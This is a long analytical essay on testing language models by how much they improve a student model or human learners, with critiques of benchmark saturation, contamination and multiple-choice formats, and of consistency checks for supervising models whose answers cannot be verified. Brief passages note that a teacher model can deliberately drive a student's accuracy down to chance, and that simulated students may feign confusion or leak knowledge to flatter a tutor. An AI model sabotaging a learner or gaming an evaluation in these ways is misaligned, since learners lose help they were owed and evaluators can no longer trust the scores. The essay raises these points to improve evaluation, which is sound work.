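Saha, Hase and Bansal ran an early version of the teaching test in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023). Their models are long out of date, but some of the problems they ran into still affect newer tests. In the main experiments, a student model answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The student reasoned from either its own explanation or a teacher's.

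| Student | Teacher | Accuracy with its own explanations | Accuracy with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL (larger) | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Flan-T5-Large | People | 58.5% | 82.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-Large (smaller) | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B (larger) | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-7B (smaller) | 77.6% | 69.1% |

Explanations from stronger teachers helped the student and those from weaker teachers hurt it, as we would expect if the gain reflects what the teacher knows. But the explanations already contained much of the reasoning the student needed. The one about Genghis Khan mentions that he had sixteen children and Caesar had three, and that geneticists have traced the DNA of many men today to him. It doesn't state the answer, but it leaves the student very little to work out.

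A fairer test uses questions that the teacher hasn't explained. Saha and colleagues ran such a test over five rounds, each time adding two questions with LLaMA-65B's explanations to LLaMA-7B's prompt. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. Examples with answers but no explanations raised it to 59%, so the explanations added only about 2.6 points.

The choice of which questions to explain mattered more. In one setup, the teacher predicted how much each explanation would raise the student's confidence in the right answer, then explained only the most promising 40% of questions. The student, Flan-T5-Large, reached 71% accuracy, compared with 63% when the teacher explained everything. However, the teacher used the answer key to make these predictions. When it used its own answers instead, the student reached only 62%, so most of the improvement came from the key.

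The teacher can also use this method to lower the student's accuracy. When it explained the 60% of questions where it expected its explanations to help least or do the most harm, the student's accuracy fell to chance. Deliberately false explanations lowered accuracy by only about 2 points compared with ordinary ones. So a student's poor result doesn't prove that the teacher misunderstands the subject, because a teacher that knows the right answers and can predict the student's mistakes may do more harm than an ignorant one.

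### The best test-taker was a middling teacher

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teach2Eval*, turned student gain into a benchmark with about 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 60 datasets. They tested 26 teachers on four small students, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The student answers a question, and the teacher says whether the answer is right and offers guidance. The student then answers again, for three rounds in all. The teacher sees the question but not the answer options. Its score is the average gain,

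$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(P_{j,3} - P_{j,0}\right),$$

where $P_{j,0}$ is student $j$'s accuracy before any guidance and $P_{j,3}$ is its accuracy after three rounds.

The benchmark also reports separate abilities. "Judgment" is how often the teacher correctly says whether a student's first answer is right. "Guidance" is the share of initially wrong answers that students correct after one round. A third score, "reflection", covers the improvement in later rounds. These are some of the results, with the first three columns in per cent and the gain in percentage points:

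| Teacher | Answers questions itself | Judgment | Guidance | Student gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.9 | 74.5 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 75.7 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.2 | 74.1 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.9 | 53.8 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

All of these models have since been replaced by better ones. Qwen2.5-32B was the most accurate of all 26 at answering the questions itself but came 11th as a teacher, which is unlikely to be luck with so many questions. More surprisingly, the small DeepSeek model's students gained three times as much as Gemma's, even though it was much worse than Gemma at answering questions and barely better than a coin toss at judging students' answers.

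Zhou and colleagues conclude that teaching reveals abilities that direct questions miss. They may be right, but their procedure also lets teachers give away answers. The prompt allows them to guide the student "in any way you want", so a teacher that has solved the problem can pass on the solution. In a sample conversation about counting cookies, the student works out the right total, 298, but picks the option for 318. The teacher confirms that 298 is correct and tells the student to check the options. The student then picks the right letter, and the teacher gets credit for the improvement, even though it didn't come from explaining arithmetic.

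Even the word "wrong" is a hint, because a student with four options can rule out its first answer and have a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among the rest. The best guidance score was only 21%, so these students used the hint poorly, but it could still account for part of the gain.

One experiment suggests that memorised answers help a model less with teaching than with taking tests. Zhou and colleagues trained six models on 3,000 correct answers that GPT-4o had given to benchmark questions. Most then got better at answering questions but worse at teaching. We would expect this if they had learned the answers without understanding them, but the training could also have made them worse at giving guidance for unrelated reasons. The teaching scores also agree closely with public leaderboards, which is better evidence of general ability than of understanding any one concept.

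### What the student already knew

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) prevents the most direct kind of leak by never showing the teacher the test questions. The questions come from the Gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. The teacher receives only the topics a question involves, such as the definition of a function, and teaches them in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers the question with the conversation still in its context.

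The main experiment used 166 maths questions. Each teacher taught three times, and the student answered every question 64 times after each session.

| What the student received | Accuracy | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.53% | – |
| The list of topics | 64.90% | 4.37 |
| Lessons from another copy of Qwen2.5-7B | 66.54% | 6.01 |
| Lessons from GPT-5 | 67.63% | 7.10 |
| Lessons from Qwen3-235B, the best teacher | 68.16% | 7.63 |

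More than half of the student's gain with the best teacher came from the list of topics. Lessons from Qwen3-235B added 3.26 points beyond that, and lessons from a copy of the student added 1.64, although the copy knew nothing the student didn't. Some of the benefit probably comes from going over the material before answering, regardless of the teacher.

The twelve teachers' gains ranged from 6.01 to 7.63 points, a difference of fewer than three questions on the 166-question test. The published results have no error bars. For a student with about 65% accuracy, the standard error from sampling the questions could be as high as $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/166}$, or 3.7 points. Having the student answer each question many times removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from which questions are on the test. Comparisons between teachers are more precise than this because the test questions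 are the same for all of them, but the ranking still deserves little weight.

In other subjects, the choice of baseline can change the sign of the result. In physics, the student scored 3.08 points lower after GPT-5's lessons than with no help, but 2.12 points higher than with the list of topics alone, which had lowered its score by 5.20 points. In chemistry, the student lost 5.16 points with the list alone and 5.69 after the lessons. The list came with an instruction to behave like someone learning the subject, which may have made the student do worse on material it already knew.

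Li and colleagues also report that, even with no help, the student got 97.59% of questions right at least once in 64 attempts. They take this to mean that teaching mainly unlocks ability the student already has. But on multiple-choice questions the figure is very little evidence of that, because someone who guessed among four options 64 times would almost certainly hit the right one.

### Teaching skill

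A teacher's score can change a lot even when its understanding doesn't. Li and colleagues gave some teachers worked example problems as well as the topics. With the examples, the gain from GPT-5's lessons fell from 7.10 to 4.06 points and the gain from Claude 4 Opus's fell from 7.12 to 2.69, both below what the student gained from the list alone. These teachers set the examples as exercises and corrected the student's mistakes instead of explaining the topics. They presumably understood mathematics as well as before, so a low gain may only mean that a model taught ineffectively.

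*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) isolates teaching skill by giving the teacher all the subject knowledge it needs. The task uses a map of linked points with rewards. A learner travels from top to bottom to collect as much reward as possible but knows only some of the links. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one link. If the learner passed up a valuable point, it probably didn't know how to get there.

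The ideal teacher considers every set of links $K$ that the learner might know and weighs each by how well it explains the route. The value of revealing link $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_K P(K \mid \text{route})\,\big[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\big],$$

where $V(K)$ is the most that a learner who knows the links in $K$ can collect. A simpler strategy ignores the learner and reveals the link between the most valuable points. This wastes the lesson if the learner already knows that link.

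Most of the models made choices that fit the ideal strategy better than any shortcut, whereas people were split between the two approaches. In an earlier study, people taught better after practice in which they first marked three links that the learner might not know. The models could do the marking well, but it didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. The task is useful for measuring how well a teacher infers what a learner is missing, but it doesn't require any explanation in words, so the results may not apply to a chapter on dominance.

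Adapting to the learner seems to be harder in full lessons. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which AI systems made complete teaching videos for learners with specified backgrounds. The systems handled the content well but were much weaker at fitting it to the learner. These results come from ratings of the videos, not from measurements of what anyone learned. The judge model identified the weak systems, but it gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores, and its ranking of them didn't match people's preferences.

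### Human learners

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with human learners. It includes 2,383 people who practised for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They took a 27-question test in either maths or verbal reasoning, then had about five minutes to review their mistakes. Next, they spent an hour with an AI tutor or a human tutor, while a control group watched unrelated videos. Everyone then took a second test with new questions. The tutors could see the learners' mistakes on the first test but could not see the second test.

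After adjustment for starting scores, people with a human tutor gained 14.9 percentage points, and the average gains with individual AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0. But the control group also gained 7.8 points, perhaps from reviewing mistakes and getting used to the test. As with the list of topics, about half of the raw gain didn't come from teaching. Across all the AI tutors, learners gained 6.15 points more than the control group, or between one and two more correct answers.

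Northcutt and colleagues report that AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within 4.09 points of zero. AI tutoring came out 0.58 points lower, with an interval from 2.18 points lower to 1.03 higher. The margin is fairly generous, since human tutoring added only about 7 points over the control group. A tutor that produced 42% of that benefit would still fall within the margin, although the actual interval rules out a gap that large.

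The equivalence result covers all the AI tutors pooled together, after one hour of practice for one exam. It also held for maths alone, although one alternative analysis didn't confirm this. It did not hold for verbal reasoning alone, where the result for AI tutoring was 2.19 points lower. The human tutoring data come from 140 sessions, with nine tutors per section. Many of those sessions shared tutors or students, so they contain less independent information than 140 unrelated sessions would. The study had no group that practised alone, so it can't separate the effect of tutoring from that of doing practice questions. It also didn't test whether people remembered anything later.

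The most important result for evaluating understanding is that the study detected no difference among the 12 AI tutors it compared across both subjects ($p = 0.755$). People taught by Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, gained 13.1 points, and people taught by Claude Opus 5 gained 12.6. The two models may still differ in how well they understand mathematics, because GRE maths goes no further than high school and all the tutors probably knew enough to teach it. Expert tutors who compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems did find clear differences between most of the models.

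Reply speed may also have affected the gains. In maths, learners whose tutor replied faster sent more messages. Learners who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right improved more. These are only correlations, but a slow model could be at a disadvantage in a one-hour session even if it understands the subject perfectly.

#### Can simulated students replace people?

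Most teaching tests use models as students because testing people takes months and costs a lot. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring published up to the end of August 2026, just before StudentBench came out. Only 10 measured human learning, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

Studies have found good reasons not to treat simulated students as people. Teachers thought simulated students were unrealistically attentive and consistent, and direct comparisons with real students found differences in their mistakes and in how they learned. Adak and colleagues also warn that a simulated student may pretend to be confused or reveal knowledge it isn't supposed to have, both of which make a tutor look better than it is. A simulator that is good enough for one purpose may also be useless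 for another. For example, it may correctly predict which questions students will find hard but react unrealistically to a hint.

If the aim is only to find out what the teaching model understands, the student has to be unable to answer the questions before the lesson and able to use a good explanation, but it doesn't have to resemble a person. A weak model that doesn't know the concept is therefore a better student than a strong model playing a beginner. Teaching an invented concept works even better, because no student can know it in advance.

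### Separating understanding from the rest of the gain

How much the student improves depends on the teacher's understanding, its teaching skill, any answers it gave away, and what the student already knew. An evaluator can deal with the last two by hiding the test questions from the teacher and by comparing each lesson's effect with that of a list of topics and that of a lesson from a copy of the student. Teaching skill is harder to separate from understanding. An evaluator could have the same model teach some concepts that it applied correctly in the earlier steps and some that it didn't. If the student improves much more on the first group, and the concepts are about equally hard to teach, the difference probably reflects the teacher's understanding.

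The student's individual answers are also more informative than the total. Suppose a teacher believes that a strictly dominant strategy can tie with another, and teaches this to a student. The test has 40 games, 8 of which contain ties that rule out strict dominance:

| Games | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 32 without such ties | 24 | 31 |
| 8 with such ties | 4 | 0 |
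| All 40 | 28 | 31 |

The student's score rises from 70% to 77.5%, so the teacher gets credit for a 7.5-point gain even though the lesson contains a serious mistake. But the student now gets every game with a tie wrong, whereas it got half of them right before the lesson. The evaluator can look for the cause in the lesson transcript, then question the teacher about ties.

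## Whether the test adds anything to a short benchmark

A long-explanation test takes much more work than a list of short questions, so anyone planning one will want to know whether a short benchmark would give the same information.

This is a question about incremental validity, meaning what a test predicts beyond what an existing test already predicts. Take a group of models that all score 85% on a short economics benchmark. If the ones with better explanation scores go on to make fewer mistakes in real economic work, the explanation test has incremental validity. If they don't, it has none, even if explanation scores predict mistakes quite well across models in general. The explanation score could also turn out to be the better predictor of the two, in which case an evaluator might drop the benchmark. (An explanation test can be useful for other reasons. A benchmark score of 85% doesn't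 reveal that the model misunderstands ties.)

### What short benchmarks do well

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a short benchmark of about 100 everyday tasks with fixed answers. It costs less than $50 to run, which is cheap enough to repeat every day. The researchers ran it daily in the second half of August 2026 and found that scores changed enough from day to day to alter the ranking. The top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. With so few tasks, a single changed answer moves a score by about a point, so swaps between close competitors aren't surprising. Daily runs at least show how much the scores vary, which an evaluator can't learn from marking one chapter once.

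Not every benchmark is this cheap. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite one comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost $40,000.

A few short questions can also predict how a model will score on many other tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to learn how the questions relate to one another, then tried to predict the scores of the other ten. For each new model, a program chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. After only 16 questions, it could predict the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A version that favoured questions requiring fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used about 22,000 tokens to do as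 well. That is roughly 16,000 words, about as much text as two or three chapters of explanation, not counting any marking or follow-up questions.

This is a demanding standard for an explanation test to beat, but the result has limits. Krumdick and colleagues predicted performance on benchmarks, so they didn't show that 16 questions can predict performance in real work. Their main analysis also left out reasoning models. And the method is cheap only after someone has paid for dozens of other models to answer every question.

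### Where short benchmarks fall short

A benchmark can't help anyone choose between the best models once they all get nearly the same score. Evaluators call this saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 benchmarks, relative to the uncertainty in their scores. By this measure, 29 had high or very high saturation.

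That count is probably too high. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, the measure treats a benchmark with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model gets 90% of 10,000 questions right and the fifth-best gets 88%. The difference is more than four standard errors, so the benchmark clearly separates the two models. But the measure treats the 10,000 questions as 100, so it puts the gap at less than half a standard error and classifies the benchmark as highly saturated.

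Even so, many benchmarks no longer separate the best models well, and this is probably where an explanation test could add the most. But explanation tests can saturate too. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with open-ended answers and those with closed answers. The older models in the potemkin study already got nearly all their definitions right, which leaves little room for newer models to do better. Saturation may also be good news, since it can mean that models have mastered the task.

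#### Contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model tested on a benchmark that was in its training data to a student who received the exam questions in advance. However, if all the models being compared were trained on the same benchmark, the best one may still score highest.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether contamination changes how models rank, using 47 public models and four benchmarks. They compared each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to reworded versions, on which a model that had memorised the original wording should do worse. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The method could detect contamination, since one model deliberately trained on test questions fell 17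 places on a maths benchmark when scored on the reworded versions.

The 47 models date from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for newer ones. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that contamination inflates scores about 2.5 times as much in models with 8 billion parameters as in models with 1 billion, and concludes that contamination can change rankings. It can, but larger models usually score higher anyway, so the extra inflation may often exaggerate a real lead instead of reversing the order.

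If contamination adds 5 points to every model's score, the correlation between the scores and any later outcome doesn't change. In that case, being harder to contaminate would not make an explanation test a better predictor. Contamination matters more to an evaluator who wants to know whether one particular model understands dominance, because that judgment depends on the model's score rather than its rank.

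#### The multiple-choice format

The multiple-choice format may be a bigger problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would get 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may make them easier to recognise. Models that can see the question could use the same shortcut, though Chandak and colleagues point out that they don't necessarily do so.

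They then removed the options, let models answer in their own words, and had another model compare each answer with the correct one. Several models changed places in the rankings. The new method agreed with human graders much better than multiple choice did, and it cost no more, because models write longer answers when they have options to consider. Its main drawback was that they had to drop more than half of the original questions, since many don't have a single right answer without the options.

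An evaluator can avoid the worst faults of multiple choice without asking for a chapter-length explanation. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend formats in which models both construct and explain their answers. They would still keep multiple choice for some purposes, with better-written questions and scoring that discourages guessing. A test based on long explanations therefore needs to add something to a well-designed short benchmark.

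### New information or noise?

If explanation scores agree closely with benchmark scores, the explanation test is probably redundant. If they agree only weakly, it may contain new information, or it may just be noisy. A partial correlation can tell these apart, provided that someone has also measured a later outcome. It is the correlation between the explanation score $E$ and the outcome $Y$ after removing what the benchmark score $B$ predicts about each of them:

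$$r_{EY\cdot B} = \frac{r_{EY} - r_{BY}\,r_{EB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BY}^2)(1-r_{EB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the explanation score has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and the benchmark has a correlation of 0.7. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the result is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.49)(1-0.64)}} = \frac{0.04}{0.43} \approx 0.09.$$

In this case the explanation test adds almost nothing, although its correlation of 0.6 looked respectable. If the two tests correlate at only 0.36, the numerator rises to 0.348 and the partial correlation to 0.52, so the explanation test adds a lot.

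This second case assumes that the explanation score still correlates at 0.6 with the outcome. If the tests agree weakly because the explanation score is noisy, the noise will also weaken its correlation with the outcome. Noise that lowers the correlation between the tests from 0.8 to 0.36 would lower the explanation score's correlation with the outcome from 0.6 to 0.27, and the partial correlation would be only 0.03.

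| Explanation test | Correlation with outcome | Correlation with benchmark | Partial correlation | Variance in outcome explained by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 49.4% |
| New information | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 62.9% |
| Noisy | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 49.0% |

The benchmark explains 49% by itself. The explanation tests in the last two rows agree equally weakly with the benchmark, but only one of them is worth running.

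If repeating the explanation test with newly written and marked chapters gives very different scores, the test is too noisy to predict much. But stable scores don't prove that the test is useful, because a judge model that always rates longer chapters higher will also give stable scores.

### The direct comparisons

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro compared accuracy on Explain-Query-Test, in which a model answers questions it wrote from its own explanations, with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The correlation was 0.361, so the two scores share about 13% of their variance. The rest could be new information or noise, and the test has obvious sources of noise, such as mistakes in the answer keys that models write for themselves.

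The paper describes the test as predictive of MMLU-Pro and suggests using it to rank models without any outside questions. The correlation doesn't support this. The study had only five models, and a correlation of 0.361 across five data points would have a p-value of about 0.55. The reported p-value is 0.003, which fits about 65 data points, so each point is presumably one model's score in one subject. The correlation therefore mixes differences between models with differences between subjects. If physics is harder than psychology on both tests, that alone will produce a correlation, even if the tests rank the models in completely different orders. Predicting MMLU-Pro also doesn't show incremental validity, because anyone who wants to know a model's MMLU-Pro score can just run MMLU-Pro.

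The results for Teach2Eval, which scores a model by how much weaker models improve under its guidance, are more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues compared its reasoning scores with the maths ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.775 when the models answered the questions themselves. With LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, the correlations were 0.923 for teaching and 0.709 for direct answers.

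These figures allow a rough calculation of what teaching adds. According to the published reasoning scores for all 26 models, the rank correlation between teaching and answering directly is about 0.76. Treating the Arena ranking as the outcome gives a partial correlation of

$$\frac{0.911 - 0.775 \times 0.76}{\sqrt{(1-0.775^2)(1-0.76^2)}} \approx 0.78$$

for the teaching score. In the other direction, the direct score adds much less to the teaching score, with a partial correlation of about 0.31. The calculation is only indicative, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 models appear in the Arena ranking.

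So teaching seems to add a lot to this particular direct test. But the direct test was rather easy for the better models, and half of the 26 models scored between 79% and 84.5% on its reasoning questions. It was also multiple choice, while in both teaching and Arena models answer in their own words. A harder short test with free answers might have closed much of the gap. LiveBench is also a short benchmark, and the teaching score's correlation of 0.923 with it suggests that someone who already has LiveBench scores would learn little more about how models rank by having them teach.

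Arena votes measure which answers people prefer, and that is also not the outcome that matters most here. People may prefer a clear explanation with a mistake to a correct one that is hard to follow.

### A study that could settle it

In the closest study so far, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on commonsense benchmarks, control benchmarks, and eight further tasks, such as predicting what someone with a false belief will do. They then checked whether the commonsense scores still helped predict performance on the eight tasks after accounting for model size, model family and the control scores.

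The answer was mostly no, or at least not a clear yes. None of the partial correlations was statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. A second analysis predicted each model family's scores from the other families. The commonsense benchmarks considerably improved these predictions for two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about physical events, and helped less consistently with some others. The two results don't really conflict, because 23 models are too few to estimate partial correlations precisely with so many controls.

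Gevers and Daelemans used the right kind of analysis, but they didn't include an explanation test. Their models were fairly small and old, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Their further tasks were also short multiple-choice questions, some with only a few dozen items. The medical regression discussed earlier used exam accuracy and consistency together to predict mistakes, but it covered only about nine models, and nobody marked any explanations.

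#### How many models

A better study would need many more models, about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 and about 86 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.3. These numbers are right only if the models are independent of one another, which they aren't when several come from the same developer.

Short benchmarks have a large advantage in the number of models tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used scores for 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a small number of others, so the number of independent models is far smaller. But nobody has marked explanations from as many as 86 models in a comparable way.

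Researchers could learn more from fewer models by scoring each concept separately. With 30 models and 40 concepts, they could test whether a model that explains dominance worse than it explains other concepts also makes more mistakes with dominance. This is closer to the purpose of an explanation test, and it removes differences in general ability between models. The 1,200 model-concept pairs still wouldn't count as 1,200 independent results.

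#### Equal budgets and repeated grading

The explanation test and the short benchmark should be compared at equal cost, because more testing of any kind reduces noise. An explanation test that costs $20 per model could easily beat a $1 benchmark without being a better kind of test. A fairer comparison would test three ways of spending the $20: all of it on short questions, all of it on explanations, or half on each. If the mixture predicts best, explanations add something that more short questions would not. The cost of explanations has to include the follow-up questions and the marking, whether people or judge models do it.

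The short questions should also be new and cover the same concepts as the explanations. Otherwise, the explanation test might perform better only because its questions were new or more relevant.

Each model should write at least two chapters on each concept, and at least two markers should grade every chapter without knowing which model wrote it. This would show how much of the variation in scores comes from the chapter, how much from the marker, and how much from the model. The researchers should fix the marking rules and the analysis before they see any outcomes.

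#### Real outcomes

The hardest part is choosing what to predict, because a convenient substitute for the real outcome can mislead badly. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of real maths lessons for fourth- and fifth-graders, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' students had learned. Models' ratings that matched the observers' more closely did not match the learning gains more closely, and some matched them less. Giving more weight to ratings from models that did well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge often made the match with learning worse.

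Learning gains are a noisy measure, and rating a lesson is different from explaining a concept. But a researcher who used the observers' ratings as the outcome would have picked the wrong models for finding lessons that help students learn. An explanation test has the same problem if the outcome is another judge model's rating, since the two judges may agree only because they rate the same kind of writing highly.

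For dominance, a suitable task might be to find the mistakes in students' solutions from a game theory course that took place after the models' training ended. The course's teachers would locate the mistakes beforehand, with the help of a program that solves the games. The test would measure the share of real mistakes that each model finds and the number of correct steps that it rejects.

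## Using explanations to supervise models whose answers people cannot check

Finding mistakes in students' game theory works as a test because the teachers can locate the mistakes beforehand. But a supervisor has no answer to check against if a model says that an event has a 30% chance of happening by 2035, or recommends a chess move that no human player understands. Some forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but people usually have to make the decisions that depend on them before then.

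A supervisor who cannot check a model's answer can still read its explanation, compare the answers it gives to related questions, and see whether the explanation fits what the model does next.

### Consistency checks without an answer key

When a model judges its own examples, the evaluator compares two answers about the same case. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) also compares answers to different questions whose true answers must be related. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, and anyone can check this without knowing how good the team is.

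Each check has a condition $P$ on the questions and a condition $Q$ that the true answers must meet whenever $P$ holds. A model $f$ is consistent if, for all questions,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays at a superhuman level. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In the most extreme published example, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. The true chance is the same on both boards, so at least one estimate must be off by 34.5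 points or more, though the check doesn't show which one.

In another check, Leela plays the move it recommends. If the move is the best one, its rating of the position should hardly change. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after the move it gave Black no chance at all. The move let White force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two ratings must be wrong. But both could be right if Black had a better move, in which case the mistake was in the recommendation. So failing the check proves that Leela made a mistake, but someone may still have to work out where.

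The same method works for forecasts. Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, both long since replaced, 380 questions about the future in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | What consistency requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
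| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, the forecast 100-metre world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. In the negation check, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so any difference above 0.04 counts as strong. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance, and A a 60% chance if B happens. It should then give B a 48% chance if A happens. If it gives 39% instead, the two sides are 0.24 and 0.195, the score is 0.21, and the violation is strong. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures as models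 improve, and they may be right, but this row is weak evidence for that.

Passing the checks proves very little. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question, including the conditional ones, never violates the negation, paraphrase or Bayes checks. Checks on strict dominance have the same problem. Swapping the rows or adding 10 to every payoff shouldn't change whether a model calls Up strictly dominant, and raising Up's payoffs shouldn't make it stop doing so. A model that wrongly accepts ties would pass all three checks. To catch the error, someone has to think to ask the earlier question about two strategies with identical payoffs.

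Improving a model on one check may not help with the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass known checks could easily end up with one that fails unknown checks. The medical study also gave reason to doubt that more consistent models make fewer mistakes.

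Serious violations are also rare in strong systems, so random testing can miss them. In a stronger version of Leela, random search found rating differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, while a search that repeatedly modified positions to increase the difference found them in 0.09%.

The method can be useful even where people disagree about the right answer, as long as they agree on how two cases compare. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it denied bail but then approved it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. Lawyers may disagree about whether a given defendant should get bail, but hardly anyone would defend both decisions.

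### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

A supervisor who can't check an answer would at least like to know what the model will do in the next case. This is what counterfactual simulatability measures. A typical test goes like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version.
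3. The predictor predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The model answers the changed question, and the evaluator counts how often each kind of prediction was right.

The procedure needs no answer key, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A high score therefore shows only that the model's answers can be predicted from its explanation. For example, a model that accepts ties, and whose explanation includes that rule, would score very well.

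Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of the recent tests, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person in a few standard features and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In these, the changed question came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. Five models made the predictions, four of which were also among the 18. The main measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed:

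$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, removing about 35% of their errors ($9.55/27.5$). Across the 18 models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. Very small models did worst, but above a modest size there was no clear trend with size.

Explanations were also useful when they came from a different model. Mayne and colleagues replaced some of the models' own explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. These removed 28–33% of the errors, compared with 30–36% for the models' own explanations. Self-explanations did better by a statistically clear margin in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Around nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply,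 probably the reasons that would lead any sensible reader to that answer.

Better predictors also benefited less:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

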